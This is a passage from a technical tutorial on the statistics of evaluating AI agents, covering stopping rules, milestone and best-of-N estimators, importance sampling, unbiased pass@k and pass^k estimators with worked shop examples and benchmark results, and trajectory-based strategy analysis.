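These numbers are large compared with most agent evaluations. The shop made 400 runs in total, and measuring one task with a middling success rate to within 5 points would take almost all of them. Doing this for all 40 tasks would take about 15,400 runs. Ten runs per task are enough to separate tasks the agent nearly always passes from those it nearly always fails, but not to distinguish a 60% task from an 80% one. If the shop needs to know the refund task's success rate that precisely, it should run that task more times.

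### Deciding when to stop

All of these calculations assume that the results did not influence which runs the evaluator made or kept. If a developer reruns a task until the agent succeeds and reports only the last run, the pass rate is 100% whatever the true success rate θ is. Counting every run and reporting one pass in N still gives an average rate of 40% when θ is 20%, because an early success ends the test before later failures can lower the rate.

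Discarding failed runs as flukes has a similar effect. If an evaluator checks only the failures for flukes and discards a fifth of them, a true success rate of 50% would be measured as 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. Successes can be flukes too, so any rule for excluding runs has to apply equally to successes and failures.

An interval is less reliable if the evaluator keeps checking it and stops once it looks decisive. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only if the number of runs is chosen in advance. Each check is another chance for the interval to exclude the true θ. In a large evaluation with ten evenly spaced checks, at least one of the ten 95% intervals will exclude it about 19% of the time.

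The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. The shop did this, choosing ten runs per task and reporting all of them. If it later wants more precision on the middling tasks, it can run each of those another 90 times and estimate θ from the new runs alone. The first ten results decided which tasks to repeat, but they don't affect the new outcomes.

Evaluators who want to stop early can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals wide enough that, with probability 95%, every one of them contains θ. They can then look after each run and stop whenever they like. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple construction that divides the 5% chance of error among all possible looks. After n runs, the interval is the pass rate plus or minus

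√(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

At 100 runs, this interval is about ±26 points, compared with ±10 for an ordinary interval at θ = 0.5. Reaching ±10 points takes almost 900 runs instead of 96, though more refined methods need fewer runs. *CELEUS* (2026) tested one such method on language-model benchmarks, stopping when the interval was 5 points wide. The final intervals missed their target less than 5% of the time on every dataset, but the tests did not show that the intervals at every earlier look were valid together.

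*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) instead uses the Bayesian stopping rule principle. The posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. After four failures and then a success, a uniform prior gives a Beta(2, 5) posterior, with a 95% credible interval from 4% to 64%, whether the evaluator planned five runs or planned to stop at the first success. This posterior is correct if every run is in the data and the prior fairly describes what the evaluator knew. But such intervals aren't guaranteed to contain θ 95% of the time for every value of θ. An evaluator who has to convince someone with a different prior is safer with a fixed budget or a confidence sequence.

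### Partial credit

Because runs are expensive, evaluators have tried to learn more from each one than whether it passed or failed. An agent that fails the Mei Davis task after finding the order and working out both savings has done better than one that never finds the order. A grader can give credit for each completed step, so average progress can show improvement even while every run fails.

But average progress does not estimate θ. One agent might always complete the first four of five steps and fail the last. Another might complete every step in 80% of runs and none in the rest. Both average 80% progress, but θ is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier work, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of individual steps but completed every step in 18.5% of its runs.

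Partial credit can change which model looks better. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports the completion rate and average progress of seven models on the same tasks. GLM-5.1 completed more tasks than Qwen3.5-27B (59.8% compared with 56.1%) but made less progress on average (75.1% compared with 79.1%). An evaluator who uses partial credit should report it beside the pass rate.

When the route is fixed, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps can give the success rate for the whole task. If a task has ten steps and the agent passes each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs. The prompt prescribed a strategy, so the researchers knew the correct move at every step and could estimate the error rate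 from a random sample of steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found a similar pattern across METR's research-engineering tasks. The results fit well with a model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. Under this model, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord leaves open whether the pattern holds for other sets of tasks. The pattern also describes averages over tasks of a given length, so it can't replace runs of a particular task. Agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so a failed step doesn't always mean a failed run.

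### The milestone method

Multiplication can also allow for steps that depend on one another. Phuong and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed a way to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate success on tasks so hard that an agent might fail every ordinary run. Their milestone method works as follows:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a set order.
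2. Run the agent many times from the start and record the share of runs that reach the first milestone.
3. Start new runs from a state in which the first milestone is already complete, and record the share that reach the second.
4. Continue to the end and multiply the shares.

In symbols, θ = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁), where each factor after the first is the chance that the agent reaches a milestone given that it has reached the one before. The starting state in step 3 can come from a human-written solution or from an earlier run that reached that state.

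Suppose a task has two equally long halves and the agent has a 10% chance of completing each, so θ is 1%. The agent then has a 37% chance of failing all of 100 full runs, and the standard error of the pass rate is about 1 percentage point. Running each half 100 times instead takes about the same amount of work and reduces the standard error to about 0.43 percentage points. The estimate improves because the milestone method tests the second half 100 times, while only about ten of the full runs would attempt it from a good position.

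Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) showed in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that milestones reduce the variance in general, provided the agent must pass through all of them. They tested the method on ten tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, comparing 100 runs per milestone with 100 full runs. For the later milestones, each run continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

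When they counted a full run as successful only if it submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the milestone estimates agreed with the full runs on nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, as an evaluator normally would, the method underestimated success. The true rate then fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on seven of the ten tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, along with results for the expert method described next.

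| Task | Full runs, final answer only | Full runs, every milestone | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Freon volume | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Scavenger hunt | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Secret Santa | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Collatz sequence | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Double then double | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| Agent script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

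The method multiplies milestone success rates, so it leaves out runs in which the agent solves the task after skipping a milestone or by finding another solution. More runs make the estimate more precise but don't remove this error. It affected even these tasks, which Højmark and colleagues had chosen because their steps depended on one another. The method would be less suitable for a task such as fixing several bugs, which an agent can do in any order.

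The starting states can also distort the estimate. A human-written solution may leave the work tidier than the agent would have, which makes the next milestone easier. If the evaluator restarts from the agent's own runs and only a few reached the milestone, any flaws in those few will affect the whole next stage.

### Expert best-of-N

On tasks where the agent could not get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert help it. At each turn, the model writes N possible replies. Software sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and the expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The run continues from that reply. If the expert picks the i-th reply, the method multiplies the estimate of θ by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first reply, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The idea is that an agent that needs a lot of help would rarely succeed alone.

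The penalty is too large for easy steps. If every reply on the list would make progress, the agent needs no help, but the estimate still halves. Ten such steps reduce it to 1/1,024. In "Double then double", the agent only has to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it, for eight submissions in all. It succeeded in 96% of full runs, but the expert method gave 0.4%, the same estimate as choosing the first reply at all eight steps would produce. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true rates.

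They also identified that a correct version would need the weights used in *importance sampling*, where an evaluator makes a rare event more common and then weights each observation to undo the change. The weight is the probability of the trajectory under the original agent divided by its probability under the altered procedure. Suppose an agent deletes a file with probability 0.1%, and an altered version deletes it with probability 10% but is otherwise identical. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.01, so 12 deletions in 100 altered runs give an estimate of 0.12%. The factors 1/(i(i + 1)) are not probability ratios of this kind.

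### Newer estimators

*Splitting* is similar to the milestone method but more careful. It saves the complete state of a simulation when it reaches a chosen level and starts new runs from there. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), a paper on failures in communication networks, the product of the shares is an unbiased estimate if the runs at each level are independent and their starting states have the right distribution. Every route to the event must also cross every level. In the Davis task, finding her order would be a safe level because the agent can't process the return without it. Reporting the savings before processing the return would not be a safe level, because a run can pass with those steps in either order.

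*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) uses saved states to resume conversations with customer-service agents from the middle, giving the simulated customer different replies. Adding even one such branch to eight full runs found more failures for the same amount of generated text. This helps a developer find faults, but the share of failing branches does not estimate 1 − θ, because the method chooses replies for variety rather than by how often customers would give them.

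In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling with the correct weights. They adjust a copy of the model until a rare output becomes common, sample from the copy and reweight the results. They tested the method on more than 300 events. For the rarest events on GPT-2, with probabilities below one in ten million, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repetitions. Ordinary sampling would need more than ten million runs on average to produce one such event.

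The method requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside evaluators of commercial agents rarely have. Yang and colleagues tested it only on text written by two small models, of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. An agent's trajectory is much longer than such text. Each run's weight in the estimate is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the original and the copy can multiply until a few runs dominate the estimate.

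## Success within several attempts and success on every attempt

The success probability θ describes a single run, but many uses of an agent involve several. A programmer can ask a coding agent for five versions of a repair and keep one that passes the project's tests. A shop may give its agent the same refund request many times and need it handled correctly every time. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent runs on a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed:

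pass@k = 1 − (1 − θ)ᵏ

pass^k = θᵏ

Pass@k and pass^k both equal θ when k = 1, but the difference between them grows quickly as k increases. An agent with θ = 0.8 has a pass@5 of 99.97% and a pass^5 of 32.8%.

### Which measure suits which use

pass@k became a standard measure in research on code generation, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced its usual estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It suits that work because tests can separate a working program from broken ones. If nobody can tell which of five attempts is correct, a high pass@5 is of little use to the person who has to choose.

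Reliable checkers are harder to find for business tasks. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on Thinkingbox to see how many would have passed a simpler check. In 67% of them, the agent had changed some records, ended the conversation cleanly and received no error from its last tool call. Suppose a shop relies on those signs and attempts a task up to five times, stopping at the first run that looks successful. If θ is 0.3, pass@5 is 83%. But if the check accepts every correct run and 67% of failed ones, the shop gets a correct result only about 39% of the time, because it often accepts a failed run before reaching a correct one.

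pass@k also assumes that every attempt starts afresh. An evaluator can restore the records between runs, but a shop can't always do so. If the first attempt refunds the wrong item, the second begins with that refund already made.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 to measure consistency in customer service, where each attempt affects a real customer. It also suits unattended work, such as a stock update an agent runs every night for a month. For a customer who makes a single request, only θ matters, so pass^k should accompany the pass rate rather than replace it.

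### Estimating both measures from the same runs

Suppose an agent passes c of its n runs on a task. The evaluator can imagine every possible group of k runs chosen from those n. The number of such groups is C(n, k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!). A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) groups like that. A group contains only successes if all its members come from the c successes, and there are C(c, k) of those. The two estimators are therefore

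estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, k) is zero if a is less than k. Both are *unbiased*, meaning that over many repeated evaluations their average equals the true value. Any group of k runs consists of k independent draws, so it has probability θᵏ of containing only successes. Averaging over all the groups leaves that expected value unchanged, even though the groups overlap.

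For a task with 7 successes in 10 runs, there are 252 groups of five, of which 21 contain only successes, so the estimated pass^5 is 21/252, or 8.3%. The three failures can't fill a group of five, so the estimated pass@5 is 100%. The same calculation for each of the shop's 40 tasks gives:

| Successes in 10 runs | Number of tasks | Estimated pass@5 | Estimated pass^5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
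| 9 | 8 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 6 | 100% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 77.8% | 0% |
| 0 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| **Mean over 40 tasks** | | **82.7%** | **36.3%** |

Milletarì and Kundu warn against putting the overall pass rate straight into the formulas, because averaging first and then taking a power gives a different result from taking the power on each task and then averaging. With the overall rate of 63%, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.37⁵, or 99.3%, and a pass^5 of 0.63⁵, or 9.9%, but these figures treat every task as if it had θ = 0.63. In the shop's results, six tasks never succeeded, so extra attempts may not help them, and ten tasks always succeeded, so requiring success on every attempt lowers their rate little.

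The 9.9% is the right figure for a different case, in which five customers each bring a request drawn at random from the 40 tasks. Each request then succeeds with a probability equal to the mean of θ, so all five succeed with a probability of about 0.63⁵. If all five customers bring the same randomly drawn request, that probability rises to about 36.3%, because the shop's agent is consistently better at some requests than others.

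### Why the estimates are noisy when k is close to n

Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five, but they provide much less evidence than 252 separate experiments because most pairs of groups share runs. Milletarì and Kundu use this overlap to explain the exact variance of the estimators.

The variance of an average equals the average *covariance* over all pairs of its terms, where covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Two groups with no run in common are independent and have zero covariance. Two groups that share r runs contain 2k − r different runs between them, so they both consist entirely of successes with probability θ²ᵏ⁻ʳ. If they were independent, the probability would be θ²ᵏ, and the difference between the two is their covariance. Weighting each possible overlap by how often it occurs gives

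variance of estimated pass^k = Σ wᵣ (θ²ᵏ⁻ʳ − θ²ᵏ), summed over r = 1 to k

where wᵣ = C(k, r) × C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k) is the chance that two groups picked at random share exactly r runs. Replacing θ with 1 − θ gives the variance for pass@k.

When k is close to n, any two groups of k runs are nearly the same. Two groups of eight chosen from ten runs must share at least six. They share exactly six with probability 28/45, seven with probability 16/45 and all eight with probability 1/45. With θ = 0.8, the true value is 16.8%, and the formula gives a standard error of 30 percentage points. The table shows how the noise grows with k for the same θ and ten runs, and the estimates an evaluator would report after exactly eight successes.

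| k | True pass^k if θ = 0.8 | Standard error | Estimate from 8 successes in 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80.0% | 12.6 points | 80.0% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 20.4 points | 62.2% |
| 5 | 32.8% | 28.9 points | 22.2% |
| 8 | 16.8% | 30.0 points | 2.2% |

With k = 8 and n = 10, the estimate can take only four values. Ten successes give 100%, nine give 20%, eight give 2.2%, and seven or fewer give zero. If θ is 0.8, these values have probabilities of 10.7%, 26.8%, 30.2% and 32.2%. The estimator is unbiased, so their weighted average is the true value, 16.8%, but the closest estimate a single evaluation can give is 20%. Doubling the runs to 20 reduces the standard error to about 18 percentage points.

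Averaging over tasks reduces the error because some of the tasks' errors cancel. For the shop's fixed set of 40 tasks, using each task's pass rate as θ in the variance formula gives standard errors of 1.6 points for the overall pass rate, 1.5 for pass@5 and 2.7 for pass^5. These standard errors are somewhat too small because the formula gives zero variance for every task with ten successes or none.

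### Eight users in a row

The noise matters when someone uses an estimated pass^k as a prediction. In *AgentWorld*, Agarwal, Das and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tests agents with simulated customers of different personalities. For an example agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, they calculate a pass^8 of 2.2% and take this to be the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience.

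The 2.2% is 1/45, because only one of the 45 possible groups of eight trials contains no failure. For the true chance to be 2.2%, θ would have to be about 62%. If θ were 80%, as the pass rate suggests, the chance would be 16.8%. The exact 95% interval for θ after eight successes in ten trials is 44.4% to 97.5%. Raising both ends to the eighth power gives an interval for pass^8 of about 0.2% to 82%, so ten trials provide very little information about how likely the agent is to succeed with eight users in a row.

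Real users also make different requests, while pass^8 covers eight runs of the same task. In the shop's evaluation, the mean estimated pass^8 is 29.0%, which applies to eight customers who make the same request. For eight customers with unrelated requests, the estimated chance that all eight succeed is 0.63⁸, or 2.5%. That figure assumes independent outcomes, but if a payment service fails for an hour, several customers in a row may have the same problem.

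A similar difficulty affects an AgentWorld experiment in which Agarwal and colleagues ran a customer-support agent 16 times for each combination of task and personality. On a task about refund eligibility, the estimated pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 across personalities, which corresponds to 14 and 15 successes in 16 runs. One extra success more than doubles the estimate, so the range is weak evidence that personality affected the agent's reliability on that task.

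### The bias of the simpler estimate

You can also estimate pass^k by raising the task's pass rate to the power k, giving (c/n)ᵏ. This *plug-in* estimate avoids the sudden drop to zero when c is less than k. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 8, it gives 0.8⁸, or 16.8%, which seems more sensible than 2.2%.

Its drawback is that it is too high on average when k is greater than 1 and θ is neither 0 nor 1. The simplest case is k = 2. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, so

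average of (c/n)² = θ² + θ(1 − θ)/n

With θ = 0.8 and ten runs, the plug-in estimate of pass^2 averages 65.6%, while the true value is 64%. The error grows with k because, when k is high, lucky results raise the estimate by more than unlucky results lower it. At k = 8, the estimate averages 28.7%, while the true value is 16.8%.

Milletarì and Kundu also explain the bias in terms of sampling. The plug-in is equivalent to picking k runs from the observed ones with replacement, so it can pick the same success twice and count it as two. The unbiased estimator picks without replacement, so the k runs are all different. But for pass@k, the plug-in is too low on average. In the shop's evaluation, the plug-in gives a pass^5 of 39.8% instead of 36.3%, and a pass@5 of 81.2% instead of 82.7%.

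For one task with few runs, the unbiased estimator is only slightly more accurate than the plug-in. In the example with θ = 0.8, ten runs and k = 8, their typical errors, counting both bias and noise, are about 30 and 31 percentage points. The unbiased estimator is better for a benchmark average, because averaging over hundreds of tasks reduces the noise but not a bias that runs in the same direction across tasks. For a single task, the interval for θ, with both ends raised to the power k, is more informative than either estimate.

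### Twenty runs on each Thinkingbox task

Thinkingbox shows that models can look different when an evaluator measures consistency as well as average success. Li and colleagues rewrote confidential company cases as 507 tasks with invented people and records. An agent might correct a refund, change a hotel booking, update a car-insurance claim or give an employee access to software. GPT-5.4-mini plays the customer in every task. It sends at most ten follow-up messages and reveals some facts only if the agent asks for them.

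At the end of each run, a program compares the company's records with the one correct final state. It rejects missing changes, wrong values and extra changes such as a duplicate ticket. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks that the final message meets a requirement, such as keeping a hotel's classification confidential. A run passes only if it meets every condition.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task. The table shows five of the 18 models they tested. The last three columns give the number of tasks that each model passed in all 20 runs, in only some runs, and in none.

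| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average success rate, but Astra is more consistent. It passed 231 tasks on every attempt and failed 147 on every attempt, so its result on a task was usually predictable. Kimi-K3 passed only 68 tasks on every attempt, but it passed all but 31 at least once. Its pass@20 is 93.9%, the highest of any model tested, compared with 71.0% for Astra. Kimi-K3 might suit a company that has a reliable checker and can undo failed attempts, while Astra might suit one that needs the same request to work every day, provided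 its requests resemble the ones Astra can do.

The figures in the pass^20 column may come from different calculations. Li and colleagues say they use the plug-in estimate, because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so can't be used to distinguish between weak models. With k = n = 20, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks that the model always passed. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly this share, 241/507, while the figures for the other four models are higher than their shares. The unbiased estimates are 47.5% for Opus 5, 45.6% for Astra, 25.2% for GPT-5.4, 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. Using them for all five models keeps the same order and the large gaps.

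Requiring 20 successes in a row also magnifies small faults in the test. Li and colleagues count system errors as failures, so if such errors randomly ended 1% of runs, an otherwise perfect agent would have a pass^20 of 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Faults in the simulated customer could have a similar effect. Two language models audited 19,390 of the customer's messages and marked 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim, although human reviewers agreed with only about half of the marks they checked. Faults in the test may therefore cause some of the inconsistency. But every model faced the same tasks and simulated customer, so these faults are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Astra and Kimi-K3.

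### Why ten runs cannot reveal pass@20

The unbiased estimators work only when k is no larger than n. An evaluator with ten runs per task may still want to know what would happen with 20 or 1,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that, in general, no number of additional tasks would provide enough data to determine this.

A small example shows why. Suppose the evaluator runs each task three times, and the tasks come from one of two populations:

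- In population A, half the tasks have θ = 0.25 and half have θ = 0.75.
- In population B, one task in eight has θ = 0, one in eight has θ = 1, and the rest have θ = 0.5.

In both populations, with three runs per task, we expect no successes on 21.9% of tasks, one on 28.1%, two on 28.1% and three on 21.9%. We therefore couldn't distinguish the populations from this data, even with a million tasks. But pass@10 is 97.2% in A and 87.4% in B. With unlimited attempts, pass@k approaches 100% in A and 87.5% in B, where some tasks are impossible.

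The chance of seeing c successes in n runs is a polynomial in θ of degree n. The counts can therefore be used to estimate the population averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θⁿ, but generally not those of higher powers. Pass@k requires those higher powers when k is greater than n, and so does pass^k, which is the average of θᵏ. Adding tasks makes the estimates more precise, but estimating the averages of higher powers generally takes more runs per task. Some special sets of counts are exceptions because they fit only one distribution of θ.

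In the shop's evaluation, the uncertainty comes mainly from the six tasks with no successes. If θ is zero on all of them, they add nothing to pass@20. If θ is 5% on each, the agent would still fail all ten attempts at a given task 60% of the time, and each task's pass@20 would be 64%. The benchmark's pass@20 is almost 10 points higher in the second case than in the first.

Singh and Singh measured the size of this problem using public data from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), for which Brown, Juravsky and colleagues collected 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which rates of failing all 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results of only 16 attempts per problem, assuming so many problems that the distribution of counts was known exactly. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the possible rates ranged from about 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600.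 The rate calculated from all 10,000 attempts was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%. On a set of programming contests, the range with 16 attempts was 50% to 78%, a factor of less than two.

Real evaluations have far fewer problems, which adds ordinary sampling error. Singh and Singh also give a simple interval that allows for this error. In simulations with 16 attempts on each of 128 MATH problems, the interval typically ran from almost zero to 27.5%. They describe it as deliberately cautious.

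### Extrapolating with an assumed distribution

To forecast pass@k for k greater than n, researchers make an assumption about how θ varies between tasks. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tasks with θ near zero, because those still fail after many attempts. If the share of tasks with θ below a small value x is proportional to xᵃ, then the chance that all k attempts fail, averaged over tasks, falls in proportion to k⁻ᵃ for large k. For example, if θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, this average is 1/(k + 1).

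Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), assume that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit it to the observed counts and make extra attempts at hard problems. This gives a definite forecast with much less compute than running every problem thousands of times.

The forecast depends on the assumed shape being right where there are few data. Singh and Singh fitted a Beta distribution to counts from 64 attempts per problem and compared its forecasts with estimates based on the 10,000 attempts. On three of their four combinations of model and benchmark, the forecast failure rate at k = 1,000 was 6% to 43% too high. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was too low by a factor of at least 85. Because the fitted curve was smooth, it largely missed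 one isolated hard problem, which the model solved in only 13 of 10,000 attempts. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time.

These four cases don't show that Beta forecasts usually fail. Such forecasts can be useful if they have matched results at larger k on similar tasks, but the evaluator should present them as model-based forecasts and report the direct estimates for k up to n separately. If the shop cares about pass@20, the practical solution is to run its six unsolved tasks more times.

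### Should anyone rank agents by pass@k?

In *Don't Pass@k* (2026), Hariri, Samandar and colleagues argue that ranking models by pass@k gives unstable results when there are few runs. They propose ranking models by a Bayesian estimate of each one's success probability, with a credible interval to show whether a difference between models is convincing.

The instability arises because a single run can change whether a task counts as solved at least once or solved every time. If the shop's agent had succeeded once on one of the six unsolved tasks, the overall pass rate would have risen by 0.25 points, but the estimated pass@5 would have risen by 1.25. One failure on a task it had always solved would similarly have lowered pass^5 by 1.25 points. A few lucky or unlucky runs can therefore reorder agents whose scores are close.

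With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimate for a task with c successes in n runs is (c + 1)/(n + 2). If every agent has the same number of runs on every task, ranking agents by the average of these estimates gives the same order as ranking them by pass rate, though the Bayesian method describes the uncertainty better. The method can also estimate pass^k. Eight successes in ten runs give a posterior mean of 17.0% for pass^8, compared with 2.2% from the unbiased estimator, but the interval is still wide.

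The objection is persuasive when the aim is to find the agent most likely to succeed in one run, but weaker when the aim is to learn what repeated attempts can achieve, which can't be determined from the average success probability. Astra and Kimi-K3 would have looked almost equal on Thinkingbox if Li and colleagues had reported only pass@1.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* gives another reason to keep pass@k. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, lets an agent solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They ran each agent 64 times per problem and used a version of pass@k that also limits how often the agent can consult its search tool.

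In some of the questions, the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With up to five searches per run, the untrained agent solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once, and the trained agent solved 81. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one. It also gained five and lost one on another 100 questions whose two searches were independent. On the questions with dependent searches, the two agents were almost tied on a single attempt and the gap widened as k grew, so comparing single-attempt pass rates would not have revealed it.

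Zhai and colleagues conclude that training expanded what the agent could do, but the evidence from these questions is weak. If training had no effect and each of the six changed questions was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split of five to one or more uneven would occur about 22% of the time. At k = n = 64, the measure records only whether a question was ever solved. An agent with θ = 1% on a question has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 runs, so one agent could easily solve such a question and the other fail to by chance. Running the untrained agent another 500 times on each of the five gained questions would be a stronger test, because a success rate of 1% would then produce at least one success more than 99% of the time.

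## Inferring the agent's strategy from its trajectories

Pass rates, pass@k and pass^k count successes without showing how the agent reached them. Two agents that both pass 63% of their runs may fail for different reasons and need different fixes. An evaluator has to read the trajectories to find those reasons.

A *strategy* is a recurring route through a task, such as reading the shop's rules before issuing a refund. The policy's probabilities for individual actions together determine how often the agent takes each route, so an evaluator can treat the policy as a probability distribution over routes.

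### Two routes to a refund

Take another invented task, in which a customer wants a refund for a lamp that arrived broken. On route A, the agent finds the order, reads the rules on damaged goods and then issues the refund. On route B, it issues the refund as soon as it has found the order, usually for the wrong amount. It takes route A in 60% of runs and succeeds in 95% of those. It takes route B in the other 40% and succeeds in 15%. The success probability is

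θ = 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.63

This happens to equal the shop's pass rate over all 40 tasks, but here it describes a single task.

The outcome of one run has a variance of 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233. Part of that comes from the difference between the routes and the rest from chance within each route:

between routes: 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.63)² + 0.40 × (0.15 − 0.63)² = 0.154

within routes: 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.080

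About two thirds of the variance therefore comes from the choice of route. Making route A perfect would raise the success rate by only 3 percentage points, while getting the agent to take route A every time would raise it by 32, provided the route itself causes the success.

A single trajectory shows only one route, so someone who reads one successful run would have no reason to suspect that route B exists. Ten runs would almost certainly include both routes, but they would miss a route with a 5% share about 60% of the time. The chance of seeing such a route at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first reaches 95% at 59 runs. (Estimating the total share of routes that nobody has seen yet is a separate problem, covered later.)

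### Choosing what to compare

The evaluator must first choose which features of the trajectories to compare. The order of the tool calls separates the two lamp routes, but not a run that refunds the lamp from one that refunds the whole order, because those differ only in an argument, a value the agent passes to the tool. For a coding agent, the files it opens and edits may be more informative than the tools it uses. Choosing the features before looking at the grades is safer, because out of dozens of features, a few will correlate with success by chance.

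Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured tool order and arguments separately. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 trajectories. The simulated tools always returned the same reply to the same call, so the differences between runs came from the models. The similarity of two runs' tool sequences was

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence)

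where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. This similarity averaged 0.87. For arguments, the measure was the share of values that two runs had in common at each step, and it averaged 0.69. The same agents therefore look steadier to an evaluator who compares tools than to one who compares exact arguments.

Runs with an average similarity of 0.87 can still follow routes with very different success rates. In the lamp task, route A has three calls and route B has two, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Two randomly chosen runs take the same route 52% of the time, so the average similarity is 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.67, or 0.84. The average is this high even though one route succeeds six times as often as the other.

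Yagubyan also found that combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument similarity had no detectable correlation with correctness. The paper concludes that differences in arguments are harmless and that tool similarity can indicate reliability without any grades. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A run counted as correct only if it had called all the required tools, so skipping a tool lowered both similarity and correctness. Easy tasks may also produce runs that are both similar and correct, without either causing the other. Differences in arguments can also matter, since the amount of a refund is an argument.

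A coarser description counts how often an agent uses each kind of action at each step. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, did this for five models in a grid game where the player sees only nearby squares and must collect keys and leave through a door. The stronger models spent their early steps scanning and measuring, and afterwards mostly moved. Such a profile is an average, so it may not resemble any single run. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), a study of code repair, makes the same point about progress. The average distance from a correct repair can shrink gradually even when each run covers that distance in one jump, because the jumps happen at different times.

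### Coding the trajectories and checking the codes

If a task has a few obvious routes, the evaluator can define each one in words, such as "reads the damage rules before the first refund call". A program, a model or a person then applies the definitions to every trajectory. If the routes aren't obvious, a clustering algorithm can group similar trajectories, and the evaluator reads several from each group to see what they share.

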